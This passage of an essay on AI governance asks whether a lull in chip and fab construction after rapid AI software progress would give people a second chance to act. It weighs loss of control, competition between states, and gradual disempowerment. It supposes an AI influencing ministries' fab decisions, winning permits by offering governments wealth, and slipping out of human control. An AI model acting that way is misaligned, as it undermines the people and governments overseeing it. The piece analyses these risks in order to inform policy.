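All of this assumes that people can still control the AI at the handoff. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that six years' worth of progress would turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that are far more capable than any person and think 120 times as fast. In the middle case of the timeline, AI has made 5.5 years' worth of progress when the lull begins. Withholding new chips would still leave these systems with the chips they already run on. If people lost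 control in month ten, no one would have a chance to change course in the years that followed.

AI could also influence the people who decide whether to build fabs. By 2030, ministries might rely on AI to estimate a fab's cost, judge its risks and draft the conditions for approving it. The advice might come from the company that wants the fab, or from systems that nobody fully understands. An AI might also get a permit without deceiving anyone, if it could offer the government enormous wealth in exchange.

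Competition makes refusal harder still. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the next, and if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states, which may be able to build faster, could lose the race for advanced AI and still win the industrial one. Although spreading chip-making across more countries lets more governments object, competition also gives more of them a reason to go ahead.

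The argument for a second warning is strongest if software gains run out early. If software alone delivers only one factor of ten, as Erdil and Barnett argue, AI would be about a year ahead of the old trend when it had to wait for hardware. People would probably still be in control, and the AI would be less able to speed up construction. If software delivers six factors of ten or more, the wait may be short, and people may be unable to use it.

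People might also fail to act during a long lull. 80,000 Hours contrasts people who expect a takeoff within 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion, with people who expect chips and robots to drive the whole process over 5 to 20 years. The first group worries most about a sudden loss of control, and the second about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence. In the slower scenario, each new fab would look like an ordinary investment, so it might be hard to tell which one was a warning.

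Before a takeoff begins, governments could agree on conditions for new fabs, such as independent tests of the most advanced AI systems before a fab receives its machines. If they wait until the lull, officials may already depend on those systems for advice, and they would have to negotiate with rivals that were already building.
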